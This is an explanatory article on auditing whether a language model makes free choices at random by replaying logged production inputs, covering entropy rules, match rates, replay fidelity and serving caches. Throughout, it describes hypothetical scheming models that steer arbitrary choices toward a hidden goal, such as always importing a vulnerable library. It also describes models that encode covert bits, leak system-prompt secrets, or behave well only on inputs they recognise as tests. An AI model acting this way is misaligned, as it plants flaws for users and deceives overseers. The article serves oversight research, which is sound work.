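# Auditing a language model's randomness by replaying logged production inputs

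## Free choices, the demand for randomness, and the problem of testing it

A replay audit is a proposed way of checking whether a language model makes its arbitrary choices at random. An auditor sends the model exact copies of inputs it received in real use, repeats each one many times, and measures how much the answers vary. The idea comes from AI safety research and responds to the worry that a model with its own aims could pursue them through decisions that nobody checks because every option is acceptable.

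A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same request can yield different answers. Often many of those answers would do equally well. For example, a programmer who asks for a script to read a spreadsheet seldom cares which of several suitable libraries (packages of ready-made code) it uses. A *free choice* is a choice among answers that the task's instructions and scoring treat as equally acceptable.

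### The exploitable search problem

*Unexploitable search* (Hilton, Pfau and Irving, 2025), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how free choices could do harm and calls this the exploitable search problem. It assumes a known reward function R(x, y) that scores answer y to input x between 0 and 1. Efficient methods usually can't find the best answer, so a model's average reward need only come within a small margin ε of a near-optimal model's. Many models meet that condition, and they differ in which good answers they give.

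A misaligned model, one whose behaviour serves aims its developers did not intend, can use this slack to maximise a secret reward S alongside the visible one. It can also use its answers as an information channel, encoding in y some bits z unrelated to the request. Hilton and colleagues care mostly about secret rewards, but a definition based on the channel is easier to use because it doesn't require knowing S. They also expect that a model that can't pass much information through its choices would struggle to steer them towards a secret goal.

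Suppose a coding assistant must pick one of 16 libraries that are equally good by its instructions and scoring, and library 7 contains a weakness that reviewers have not found. An assistant that always picks library 7 delivers a working program and earns full reward every time. No single answer looks wrong, but after a thousand requests the assistant has left a thousand programs open to the same attack. *Unexploitable search* gives a less tangible example, in which researchers ask a model which experiments to run first and receive sound advice that systematically omits whatever the researchers have overlooked.

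A commenter on the post objected that the research example is ordinary sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because an answer that pointed out the oversight would beat one that did not, if the judges could recognise the point. One of the authors replied that a persuasive explanation may be hard to find even where the model can easily find the harmful answer, and that harm may build up over many steps that each look innocent. The library example avoids this dispute because all 16 options score the same.

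The problem concerns low-stakes work, where a single failure is not catastrophic and the harm comes from the pattern of failures. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the research agenda of the institute's alignment group, describes a similar problem with errors in general. Learning theory can often guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the remaining failures as randomly scattered, but in the worst case for safety, a capable model controls where they occur.

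Random choice removes that control. If the assistant draws uniformly and independently from the 16 options for each request, library 7 appears in about 63 of a thousand programs instead of all of them. A plan that needs library 7 in three particular programs succeeds with probability 1/4,096. Random choice also closes the covert channel, since a choice among 16 options can carry up to 4 bits, but a uniform draw independent of the message carries none.

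A developer might settle for an *entropy requirement*, which is weaker than perfect uniformity. It requires a model's free choices to be spread over several options to at least a stated degree. For the coding assistant, suppose no library may have a probability above 1/8 on any input. Library 7 can then appear in up to about 125 of a thousand programs, and the three-program plan succeeds with probability at most 1/512. The channel shrinks to at most 1 bit per request, because at least 3 of the 4 available bits are noise.

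### Why more entropy can bring no more safety

Reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, already has tools that encourage randomness. Entropy penalties push a model to spread its probability over many actions. GFlowNets, a family of training methods, aim to produce each answer with probability proportional to its reward. At the optimum of such an objective, the choice among good answers cannot carry hidden information. Hilton and colleagues expect that reaching this optimum is intractable in most cases. They warn that short of it, entropy can rise without improving safety, for instance when a model varies its variable names.

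A program with 20 variables, each with two equally natural names, has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million. An assistant that chooses each name by coin toss produces text with 20 bits of entropy, but it can still import library 7 in every version.

A standard technique from theoretical computer science also has problems. One picks a random hash function, which scrambles any text into k bits, and accepts only answers whose hash is all zeros. Raising k until the reward drops shows how many ways there are to do the task well. But a model might hide a vulnerability across hundreds of lines of code by varying whitespace, comments or names, so k could be in the thousands. *Unexploitable search* notes that no efficient algorithm carries out the strategy at that size. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, adds that a model could reword its preferred solution until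 the hash was all zeros. The list also asks whether one could instead prove that a system makes no use of its free parameters and picks arbitrarily among equally good options, which is what a replay audit tries to measure.

Hilton and colleagues propose a game, an idea they credit to David Dalrymple. Alice is the model in training. For each input, Bob picks a classifier that labels some answers "evil", without showing it to Alice, and she then answers. If the classifier passes her answer, she wins. If it flags her answer, Bob wins by producing one that passes and scores about as well.

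Alice wins fewer rounds if she favors some libraries over others. With 16 libraries and unlimited computation, Bob does best to pass only the library Alice picks least and flag the other fifteen. She loses every round if she always picks library 7. Picking uniformly at random wins her one round in 16, which is more than any other strategy guarantees. So at equilibrium she chooses uniformly among the high-reward answers, even though Bob never learned her secret goal.

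Uniform choice makes answers safe only to the extent that good answers outnumber bad ones. The post therefore assumes "symmetric solutions", meaning that every bad answer has a good one near it with similar reward, such as the same program with its flaw removed. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are good, which the post calls its weak goal.

With unlimited computation, the game has the same equilibrium as ordinary maximum-entropy training, so any gain would have to come from restricting Bob. He might use only classifiers that a short prompt can define, where an answer counts as evil if the prompt makes it less probable than it was without the prompt. A prompt as short as "use library 3" can specify a library, but no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables. The game would then act on differences that people can describe and leave variable names alone.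 This is a conjecture about training, and Hilton and colleagues say that they do not know whether the game handles limits on computation and data well. They also note that Alice and Bob might collude if they shared misaligned goals. According to AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the institute knows of no prior work that empirically compares GFlowNets, maximum-entropy training and such games, or that provides a simple benchmark to reveal the failure.

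### Objections, and the case for human imitation

In the comments on the post, a critic argued that the game could make a harmless model worse. If Bob has classifiers that detect evil, he also has their negations, so he gains by flagging good behaviour when Alice always behaves well. The critic said the game would then reward misbehaviour about half the time. One of the authors replied that few of Bob's classifiers concern safety, and that against a benign Alice he would mostly pick harmless structural features. The author added that randomisation might ensure that a model covers nearly all reasonable answers, or that its choices across many requests do not all serve the same side objective. Keeping the total probability of any harmful answer low is a much stronger demand, and the author doubted that the game could meet it for backdoors in code.

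Given this concession, the library rule can break up coordination across programs, but some programs will still use library 7. Randomness is therefore the wrong safeguard where even a single copy of library 7 would be a disaster.

The same critic preferred to keep the model close to what a human would do. At a point part way through the model's work, a human takes over and continues as effectively and safely as they can. Training then penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution P and the human's distribution Q:

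KL = the sum of P(y) · log₂(P(y)/Q(y)) over all continuations y.

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and it grows as the model favours actions a human would rarely take. Because human time is expensive, Q comes from a second model trained to imitate the human continuations. The critic argues that this penalty discourages behaviour that would be unusual for a human, which probably correlates with exploitation, whereas a demand for variety does not specifically discourage such behaviour.

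If human programmers spread their choices evenly over the 16 libraries, the two safeguards would require the same behavior. KL would equal 4 bits minus the entropy of the assistant's choice, and always picking library 7 would give the maximum KL of 4 bits. But if human programmers used library 3 half the time, a faithful imitator would break the 1/8 rule without any hidden aim.

Imitation has some support in simple cases. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* considers a billion classification tasks with one-token answers, of which humans label 1% for training. Training would quickly remove intentional failures on the labelled tasks, so at most a few would occur on those tasks and at most a few hundred across the billion. A long program leaves the model far more choices than a one-token label does.

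At first the author welcomed a KL penalty as an addition but thought that it shared the weakness of entropy penalties, since both measure tokens. After the critic protested, the author read the full proposal and agreed that it was different, but objected that imitation reaches a limit once models surpass the humans they imitate, and that the scheme needs fresh human work throughout training. The author had automated AI research in mind, where it did not seem safe to assume that capable enough humans would exist or have the time. If such people were cheaply available, the author could imagine preferring imitation. The remaining disagreement is therefore about the supply of competent human demonstrations, and the author agreed that a head-to-head experiment would be valuable.

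Whatever the training method, a developer would need to check the result and should not expect randomness by default. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that models do better at both before the training that turns them into well-behaved assistants than after it. An assistant that keeps choosing the same library may therefore be showing the effect of ordinary training rather than anything sinister.

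### Choice classes, min-entropy and match rate

To measure a free choice, an auditor has to ignore differences that don't affect it, such as variable names. A *choice class* is a group of answers that make the same free choice, even if they are worded differently. For example, all programs that import library 7 belong to one class. A script can sort programs into these classes by reading the import statements. Sorting research advice would require a human or machine judge, and two judges might well draw the class boundaries differently.

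Fix one input, and suppose that the answers to it fall into n choice classes with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, which add up to 1. Write P for the largest of them. The *min-entropy* of the choice is

H = −log₂ P,

measured in bits. It depends only on the likeliest class, which suits a safeguard against a model that favours one option. The rule that no library may exceed 1/8 is the same as the rule that H must be at least 3 bits.

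The *match rate*, also called the collision probability, is the chance that two independent answers to the same input fall in the same choice class. Both answers fall in class i with probability pᵢ², so

M = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

An auditor can estimate M by drawing answers and counting how often pairs agree, without knowing beforehand which class the model might favour. M also limits P. The sum contains P² as one of its terms and no term is negative, so P² ≤ M, and therefore

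P ≤ √M.

Since no pᵢ exceeds P, each pᵢ² is at most P · pᵢ. Summing over i gives a bound in the other direction, M ≤ P.

| Behaviour of the coding assistant on one input | Highest probability P | Min-entropy | Match rate M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 16 libraries | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/16 |
| Library 7 at 1/8, the rest equal | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/15 |
| Uniform over 8 libraries, never the others | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
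| Always library 7 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |

The square-root bound is safe but loose. For a perfectly uniform assistant it gives P ≤ √(1/16) = 1/4, which guarantees only 2 bits, so on its own it can never confirm that the assistant obeys the 3-bit rule. Knowing that there are exactly 16 classes helps. For a given P, the match rate is smallest when the other fifteen libraries share the remainder equally, which means that

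M ≥ P² + (1 − P)²/15.

At P = 1/8 the right-hand side is 1/15, and it increases with P from there. So if the match rate is below 1/15, the assistant follows the rule, and if it is above 1/8, the assistant breaks it. Between those values, the auditor must check how often the most common library appears. These thresholds apply to the true match rate, and an estimate from a limited number of answers has sampling error.

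The assistant in the third row of the table passes the 3-bit rule by spreading its choices evenly over eight libraries, but it could still do harm. If all eight contain weaknesses and the eight it avoids are sound, every program it writes is vulnerable. Uniform choice over all 16 would halve the damage, as the symmetric-solutions assumption implies. A rule that requires less than full uniformity gives less protection when many options serve the same hidden aim. An auditor who suspects this can regroup the classes, for example by the company that maintains each library.

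### Why tests and production logs are weak evidence

The coding assistant could cheat on a randomness check that uses *test inputs*, meaning inputs that someone has written or altered for testing and that the model may recognise as such. Suppose we check it in the obvious way, by writing some programming requests, sending each one many times and computing the match rate. If the assistant chooses uniformly among the 16 libraries on these requests but always picks library 7 in production, the check will show 4 bits of min-entropy and a match rate of 1/16, the best possible result. In production, its min-entropy is 0 bits and its match rate is 1.

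Current models often suspect that they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's testing of models before release. In 96% of runs in one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

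Such a rate could let the cheating assistant pass a test. Suppose that it recognised 96% of test inputs, chose uniformly on those, and always picked library 7 on the rest. A tester who ran each input once and pooled the results would find library 7 in 0.96 × 1/16 + 0.04 = 10% of the answers, below the limit of 12.5%. Repeating each input would reveal the preference for library 7, but only on the 4% of inputs that the assistant failed to recognise.

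The 96% does not measure cheating, because a model can suspect that it is in a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Nor does it show how often the same model has that suspicion in ordinary use. Anthropic's own figures are closer to a measure of behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company examined transcripts of its automated audits with tools that read a model's internal states, and scored whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on what the model did. The published figures therefore show that a model has an opportunity to cheat when it chooses freely among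 libraries, but they do not measure the cheating itself.

Reading the model's written reasoning would not settle whether it had recognized a test, because it could do so without writing anything about it. 凤凰网科技 also reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. Deciding whether a request looks like a test is presumably much easier than solving such problems.

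More realistic test inputs would help, but a tester can rarely be sure that nothing in them reveals the test. Production records avoid this problem. The *logged input*, the complete input that the model received in production, comes from a real user, and the logged answer is the one the model gave in real use. But the log holds only one answer to each input, a single draw from the distribution that the rule is about.

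A log would catch the crude cheat. If no library exceeds 1/8 on any input, library 7 should make up roughly an eighth of the log at most, and a thousand appearances in a thousand programs would refute that. (An innocent explanation would remain: library 7 might suit those requests better than the author of the rule supposed, in which case the choice was never free.)

A more careful model could escape the tally. For example, the assistant could choose the library from details of the request, with library 7 for programs that handle payments and library 2 for a certain customer, so that each library receives a sixteenth of the traffic. Every choice is then certain given its input, with a min-entropy of 0 bits and a match rate of 1, yet the totals look just like those of an assistant that draws at random. An auditor who guessed the right detail could sort the log by it and see the pattern, but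 there are endless details to try. The two assistants differ in whether they would pick the same library if the same request came again, and one draw per input cannot in general reveal that. The auditor needs more answers to the same input, which means sending it to the model again.

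## Why a stateless model cannot tell a replay from the original

A *replay* is a new call to the same model with a logged input, which draws another answer. If the coding assistant wrote a spreadsheet script for a user on Monday, an auditor can copy the complete input from the log on Friday, send it twenty times and count how often library 7 comes back. The count is evidence about Monday only if the assistant was as likely to use library 7 then as it is on Friday. A *stateless model* meets this condition because it keeps nothing from earlier calls. Its output distribution depends only on its weights (the numbers set in training), its current input and the sampling settings, so the distribution is the same on both days if these are unchanged.

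### The argument in four premises

The network at the core of a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate program, the sampler, draws one. A simple sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, uses a random number to pick a point on the line, and takes the token whose stretch contains that point. Suppose that each library's name is a single token and that all 16 are equally likely. Library 7 then occupies the stretch from 0.375 to 0.4375, so a random number of 0.40 selects it. The sampler draws every token of the answer this way, including any reasoning that the model writes first.

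The whole answer Y is therefore a function

Y = f(W, x, s, U)

of the weights W, the input x, the sampling settings s (such as the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities) and the random numbers U. The argument for replay rests on four premises, and each can fail in practice.

1. The answer depends on the weights, the input, the sampling settings and fresh random numbers, and on nothing else. A memory feature that carries state from one conversation to the next would break this.
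2. The replay supplies the same input, token for token. But many products insert the current time, logs may have names redacted, and a tool may return something new when the model calls it again.
3. The weights, the settings and the serving conditions are the same as in production. The *serving system*, meaning the software and hardware around the model, can upset this through a silent update or through the way it batches requests.
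4. The random numbers are independent of the model and of earlier calls. A sampler that restarts from the same seed for every request violates this, and so does a cache that returns the old answer instead of a new draw.

Write the replay's answer as Y′ = f(W, x, s, U′). The function and its first three arguments are the same as before, and U′ has the same distribution as U, so

Pr(Y′ = y) = Pr(Y = y) for every possible answer y.

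Because U and U′ are independent, the user's answer and the auditor's twenty are 21 independent draws from one distribution. The assistant could favour library 7 for the user and draw evenly for the auditor only if f had another argument that differed between the two calls, and the premises rule that out. The assistant has no clock, and if Monday's input contained the date, the copy contains the same date.

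The conclusion doesn't depend on the model's aims or abilities, so a more capable model can't escape it any more easily. Replays also identify models whose choices are simply predictable. At temperature zero, for example, the sampler always takes the most likely token, and replays at that setting will correctly show that the choice has no entropy.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), which studies agents that cannot tell a simulation from the real world, considers two objections to that assumption. The first is that it is impossible in principle, because no computer can simulate consciousness and an agent can tell whether it is conscious. The paper argues that this does not apply to AI agents, but it takes seriously the second objection, that indistinguishability is hard to achieve in practice. The first objection applies even less to a replay, which runs the same program on the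 same input rather than simulating the model. The only difference is that no user will run the script. The practical objection remains, and it covers the ways the four premises can fail.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) uses game theory to model how a misaligned agent would act in this position. A developer runs the agent through N tests before deciding whether to deploy it. In deployment, the misaligned agent gains R from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one, and it gets nothing if the developer never deploys it. An agent that knows which episode is real behaves well in every test and badly in deployment, so the tests are worthless. But if all the episodes look alike and the agent remembers none of them, it must take the good action independently in each episode with the same probability γ.

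Suppose that the developer deploys only after N good actions out of N. The misaligned agent's expected gain is then

γᴺ · (R − (R + 1)γ),

which is largest at γ = N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1). With R = 4 and nine tests, γ is 0.72, and the agent gets through all nine tests only about 5% of the time. In the rare cases where it does, it still behaves well with probability 0.72. Chen and colleagues call these the screening effect and the disciplining effect. The coding assistant faces the same bind, because any extra preference for library 7 in production appears in the replays at full strength. In a replay audit the real episode comes before the tests, but an agent that cannot tell them apart can't exploit the order.

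### An exact copy and a realistic imitation

Most tests of AI agents imitate a real situation rather than copy it exactly. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that these tests take place in simulated environments and depend on the agent being unable to tell the simulation from the real world. Developers therefore try to make the simulations more realistic, and recent work at Anthropic gives an idea of how realistic they can be.

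Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation and plays it out with the model under test. A judge model then compared the audit transcript with one from real use and chose which came from a test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the audit for real use. It would be 50% if audits and real sessions were indistinguishable.

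The main experiment used five debugging tasks, each with a test that no change to the code could satisfy and an instruction to leave the tests alone. Over 50 audits, ten per task, plain Petri had a win rate of 4.6% against real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The win rate rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and codebases to build its scenes from. The judge marked audits as "too clean" much less often, but cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the richer environment was harder for the auditor to keep track of.

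Real materials helped little in a stranger scenario, in which the model under test learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19.3%. The UK institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, and suggests that the first may be unavoidable. Many of the risks under test arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a well-informed model has reason to be suspicious however realistic the environment is.

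Newer models are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each move, had a copy of the target model criticise them, and kept the version that looked most like real use. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% on Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% on GPT-5.5. The extra realism also made the audits drift away from the behaviour they were supposed to probe.

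These win rates measure how well a judge can spot a test, not how much a model changes its behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests as the audits became more realistic. The win rates do show that an imitation can be more or less convincing, and one that scores well against one judge may still be spotted by a better judge.

No judge, however skilled, can reliably tell an exact replay from the original. Suppose a judge receives a logged conversation and one of its replays and must pick the original. The inputs are identical and the two answers are independent draws from the same distribution, so any judge will be right half the time on average. The assistant cannot tell from reading the input either, because it has nothing to compare the input with.

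This holds only for exact copies. A model can respond completely differently to two inputs that differ by a single token, so matching 9,999 of a production input's 10,000 tokens does not guarantee a similar answer. If a tester replaces a customer's name with "Test User", the result is a test input, even if everything else in it is authentic.

Imitating production inputs still has one advantage over replaying them, because a tester can pose any situation, including emergencies that have never arisen. A replay audit can use only what users have sent. This limit matters less for free choices than for rare disasters, because ordinary requests involve many free choices.

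### A model that suspects a test everywhere

A model can suspect that an exact replay is a test, but it can also suspect this of the original request. When Kissane and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate the realism of genuine Claude Code sessions, it sometimes said confidently that they were tests. They also sent Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening requests of harmful conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Both models mentioned being tested in only about 1% of their responses.

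This does not harm the argument, because the output distribution already includes the effect of the suspicion. Suppose that on a certain input the assistant treats the request as a test 30% of the time. When it does, it draws evenly from the 16 libraries, and otherwise it picks library 7. Its probability of picking library 7 is 0.3 × 1/16 + 0.7, or about 72%. This probability is the same in every replay as it was for the original request, so an auditor can measure it without knowing about the suspicion.

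If an assistant regards every input as a test and always draws evenly for that reason, the replays correctly show that users got even draws. The researcher Ivanov similarly argues that models expecting tests even in deployment are an acceptable by-product of testing in general, because what matters is that they cannot tell tests from deployment. The assistant might stop drawing evenly if it stopped expecting tests, but that would require new weights or new information in its inputs, and replays of the later traffic would show the change.

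With test inputs, by contrast, an auditor would have to correct for the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and even the direction of that correction is hard to determine. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models that behave well for testers would be expected to do better. Telling an agent only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

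### Picking inputs at random, after the fact

The argument applies to each input separately. Twenty replays of Monday's request show how the assistant chose on that request, but not how it chose on Tuesday's. An audit of a sample therefore supports a conclusion about all traffic only if the assistant could not tell which inputs would be sampled.

Suppose the auditor draws up the sample in advance and the serving system marks the chosen requests with a tag that the model can read. The replays copy the tag, so all four premises hold, and the assistant can choose evenly among the libraries on tagged requests while picking library 7 on the rest. A predictable rule for choosing the sample is almost as bad. If the audit leaves out business customers and the input reveals who the customer is, the assistant can misbehave on business customers' requests without the audit detecting it.

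The remedy is to pick inputs at random from everything the model received, after it has answered. The selection then comes too late to influence the answers, and every input has the same chance of being picked. If the assistant breaks the 1/8 rule on a fraction q of its inputs, a random sample of m inputs misses all of them with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. For q = 5% and m = 60, that is about 4.6%.

The lottery must also not depend on the logged answers. An auditor may have good reason to look more closely at requests that led to library 7, and replays of those requests are valid. But their logged answers no longer count as fair draws, because the auditor chose the requests for those answers. The selected requests also no longer represent the traffic.

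### When replay and production differ slightly

Real serving systems seldom reproduce conditions perfectly, so an auditor needs to know how much a small mismatch matters. *Replay fidelity* is how close the output distribution under replay is to the distribution in production for the same input. Let D₀ be the production distribution and D₁ the replay distribution. An event A is any set of answers, such as all programs that import library 7. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event:

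d(D₀, D₁) = max over A of |D₀(A) − D₁(A)| = ½ · (the sum of |D₀(y) − D₁(y)| over all answers y).

Suppose this distance is at most δ. A choice class is an event, so its probability under replay is within δ of its probability in production. For k independent replays, the probability of any event is within kδ of its probability for k production answers. This follows from replacing the replays one at a time with draws from the production distribution. Each replacement changes the probability by at most δ, whatever the other answers are, and after k replacements all the answers come from production.

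If δ = 0.02 and library 7 has a probability of 6.25% under replay, its probability in production is between 4.25% and 8.25%. If all 16 libraries have a probability of 6.25% under replay, the min-entropy in production is at least −log₂ 0.0825, or about 3.6 bits, which satisfies the 3-bit rule. That rule limits each library's probability to 1/8, so the assistant meets it in production if no library exceeds 10.5% under replay, and breaks it if any library exceeds 14.5%. If the highest probability under replay is between those figures, the replay can't show whether the assistant meets the rule in production.

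An assistant that always picks library 7 in production would have to pick it in at least 98% of replays. The chance that all of twenty replays contain it is at least 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 60%, which is fairly close to the exact worst case of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At fifty replays, kδ reaches 1 and the bound on joint events becomes useless. Further replays still improve the estimate of each library's probability under replay, which is within 0.02 of its production value. That 0.02 margin does not change with the number of replays.

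The match rate depends on two answers, so it can be off by up to 2δ = 0.04, which is large compared with the rule's thresholds of 1/15 and 1/8. The actual error is often much smaller. If the replays are exactly uniform over the 16 libraries, a mismatch of 0.02 can at most shift two percentage points of probability from one library to another, which raises the match rate from 0.0625 to 0.0633.

All this assumes we have reason to believe that δ is small. Rounding differences between two computer chips might produce a small δ, but a cue in the input can produce a large one. An assistant that draws evenly when the cue is present and otherwise always picks library 7 produces a distance of 15/16. Chen and colleagues prove that when agents receive noisy signals of whether a task is real, a developer who commits in advance to a testing policy can still screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly,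 given enough tests. But their result applies to signals that only partly reveal whether a task is real, and a timestamp that is always later in a replay reveals this completely.

### Choices computed from details of the input

Replays are most useful against a careful assistant that avoids detection by a tally of the log by choosing the library based on details of the request. Suppose it counts the characters in the request, divides by 16 and uses the remainder to choose. Every replay has the same number of characters, so the assistant chooses the same library each time.

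| Behaviour of the coding assistant | Match rate between answers to different requests | Match rate between replays of one request |
|---|---|---|
| Draws evenly from 16 libraries | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Always picks library 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Computes the library from the request | about 1/16 | 1 |
| Computes it half the time, otherwise draws evenly | about 1/16 | about 0.30 |

Information theory gives an exact account of the difference. Let C be the library and X the request, and measure variety by Shannon entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability of each outcome. Then

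H(C) = I(C; X) + H(C | X).

The entropy of the library over all traffic, which an auditor can estimate from the log, equals the information the library carries about the request plus the entropy that remains once the request is fixed. This total is 4 bits for both an even draw and a computed choice. With an even draw, all 4 bits remain once the request is fixed, whereas with a computed choice they are all information about the request. Replays estimate the remaining entropy directly, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which detail of the request the assistant uses.

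The choice of library can also leak information from the system prompt. If the prompt contains a confidential number, the assistant could divide it by the number of available libraries and use the remainder to pick one. Anyone who knew the scheme could then recover 4 bits of the secret from the finished program. Replays would return the same library each time, which would show that the choice wasn't random but wouldn't identify the secret.

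Replays also help an auditor tell a hidden aim from an innocent cause, such as a library the customer already uses or a habit left by training. They show which library the model favours for each request far more reliably than a single logged answer does. The auditor can then look for what the requests that lead to library 7 have in common.

No published audit appears to replay production inputs to measure how randomly a model makes its free choices. In the closest published work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues regenerate the next answer in real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. One new answer per conversation is enough to estimate an average rate of misbehaviour, but measuring a match rate requires at least two answers from the same model to the same input.

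## Caches, batches and other parts of the serving system

Sending a model the same input twice does not guarantee two independent draws. The serving system can return an old answer, reuse old random numbers or pass the request to a different copy of the model. Any of these can change the match rate even though the coding assistant chooses libraries the same way as before.

### Prefix caches and response caches

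Much of the input to a language model is repeated. Every request to a coding assistant may open with the same long instructions, and each new turn of a conversation sends all the earlier turns again. A *prefix cache* saves the network's intermediate results for the opening tokens of an input and reuses them when a later input opens with exactly the same tokens. Providers usually call this technique prompt caching. The model still processes the rest of the input, and the sampler still draws every token of the answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the model generates a new response from the cached prefix, so identical requests may still produce different outputs.

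A *response cache* stores finished answers and returns them without running the model. An exact cache returns a stored answer when the same request arrives again, while a semantic cache also does so when a new request is close in meaning. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) describes the usual semantic design. Software turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored request with the most similar list, and returns its answer if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In the paper's tests, a cache with a strict threshold of 0.99 answered 32% of chat prompts but only 9% of web searches. Lowering the threshold to 0.97 raised the chat figure to 66%. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) gives hit rates of 35–40% for production workloads.

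### How cached answers inflate the match rate

Let c be the true match rate, and let h be the probability that a replay hits a response cache holding the user's answer. On a hit, the replay is a copy of that answer and is certain to match it. Otherwise the model draws afresh, and the two answers match with probability c. The auditor therefore observes a match rate of

m = h + (1 − h)c.

If the assistant draws evenly from 16 libraries, c is 1/16. With h = 0.3, the auditor observes 0.3 + 0.7/16, or about 0.34. That is far above 1/8, the threshold for concluding that the assistant breaks the rule, so the audit raises a false alarm. Any h above 1/15, or about 7%, causes a false alarm.

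Comparing the replays only with each other, without the user's answer, still gives too high a match rate. If cache hits are independent and always return the same stored answer, two replays are both copies with probability h², so the observed match rate is h² + (1 − h²)c, or about 0.15.

In a real audit, h could be much larger than 0.3. Cui and colleagues measured how often new requests resembled old ones, but an audit replays exact copies, which have perfect similarity and should hit the cache whenever the stored answer is still available. If that answer has expired, the first replay may refill the cache, and the other nineteen then return the same script. In both cases the match rate is close to 1, and an assistant that chooses evenly among libraries looks like one that always picks the same library for that request.

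An auditor who knew h could recover the true rate as c = (m − h)/(1 − h), but small errors in h can change the result substantially. In the example above, an estimate of h = 0.28 gives c = 0.089, and an estimate of 0.32 gives 0.035. The assistant is sure to follow the rule only if c is below 1/15, or 0.067, so an error of two percentage points in h can change the auditor's conclusion. Identifying the cached answers and discarding them is safer.

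### One draw for many users

Replays with the response cache off measure the model correctly, but its users may still not be getting random choices. Suppose a thousand people ask for the same spreadsheet script in one afternoon, and a response cache answers all but the first, so the model draws only once. Library 7 still has a 1/16 chance of appearing in each program, but it now appears in all thousand or in none. A plan that needs library 7 in three particular programs succeeds one time in 16 instead of one in 4,096.

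The deployed system can therefore fail the entropy requirement even though the model meets it. Once the first answer is cached, the next user's library has a min-entropy of 0 bits, and anyone who can read the cached answer knows what that user will get.

An auditor has to measure the model and the deployed system separately. To measure the model, the auditor can replay inputs without the response cache. To measure the deployed system, the auditor can count how many production requests each stored answer served. The auditor should exclude requests that the cache answered from the pool of inputs to replay, because the model never received them. With a semantic cache, the logged answer may be a reply to another user's differently worded request.

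### Detecting a cache from outside

A company that audits its own model can look up which caches it runs. An outside auditor has to infer this, and response time is a clue because a cache saves work. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a statistical test on this idea in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. Each of their prompts was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so almost certainly nobody else had sent the same one. They sent a new prompt to produce a cache miss. To try to produce a hit, they sent a prompt up to 25 times, then sent either the same prompt again or one that shared its first 95%.

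The researchers requested only one token of output, so the response time was the time to the first token. They collected 250 timings from each procedure in random order. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether the attempted cache hits were faster. They set the significance threshold at 10⁻⁸, which makes false positives very unlikely.

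In September and October 2024 the team tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. At seven of these, one user's prompt could speed up another user's request, which might reveal what other people had sent. At least five providers changed their systems after the team told them.

A fast response to a repeated prompt could come from cached intermediate results or a cached finished answer. Gu and colleagues tested one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers. When they changed the end of the prompt, the output changed too, so the service was not simply returning stored outputs for similar prompts.

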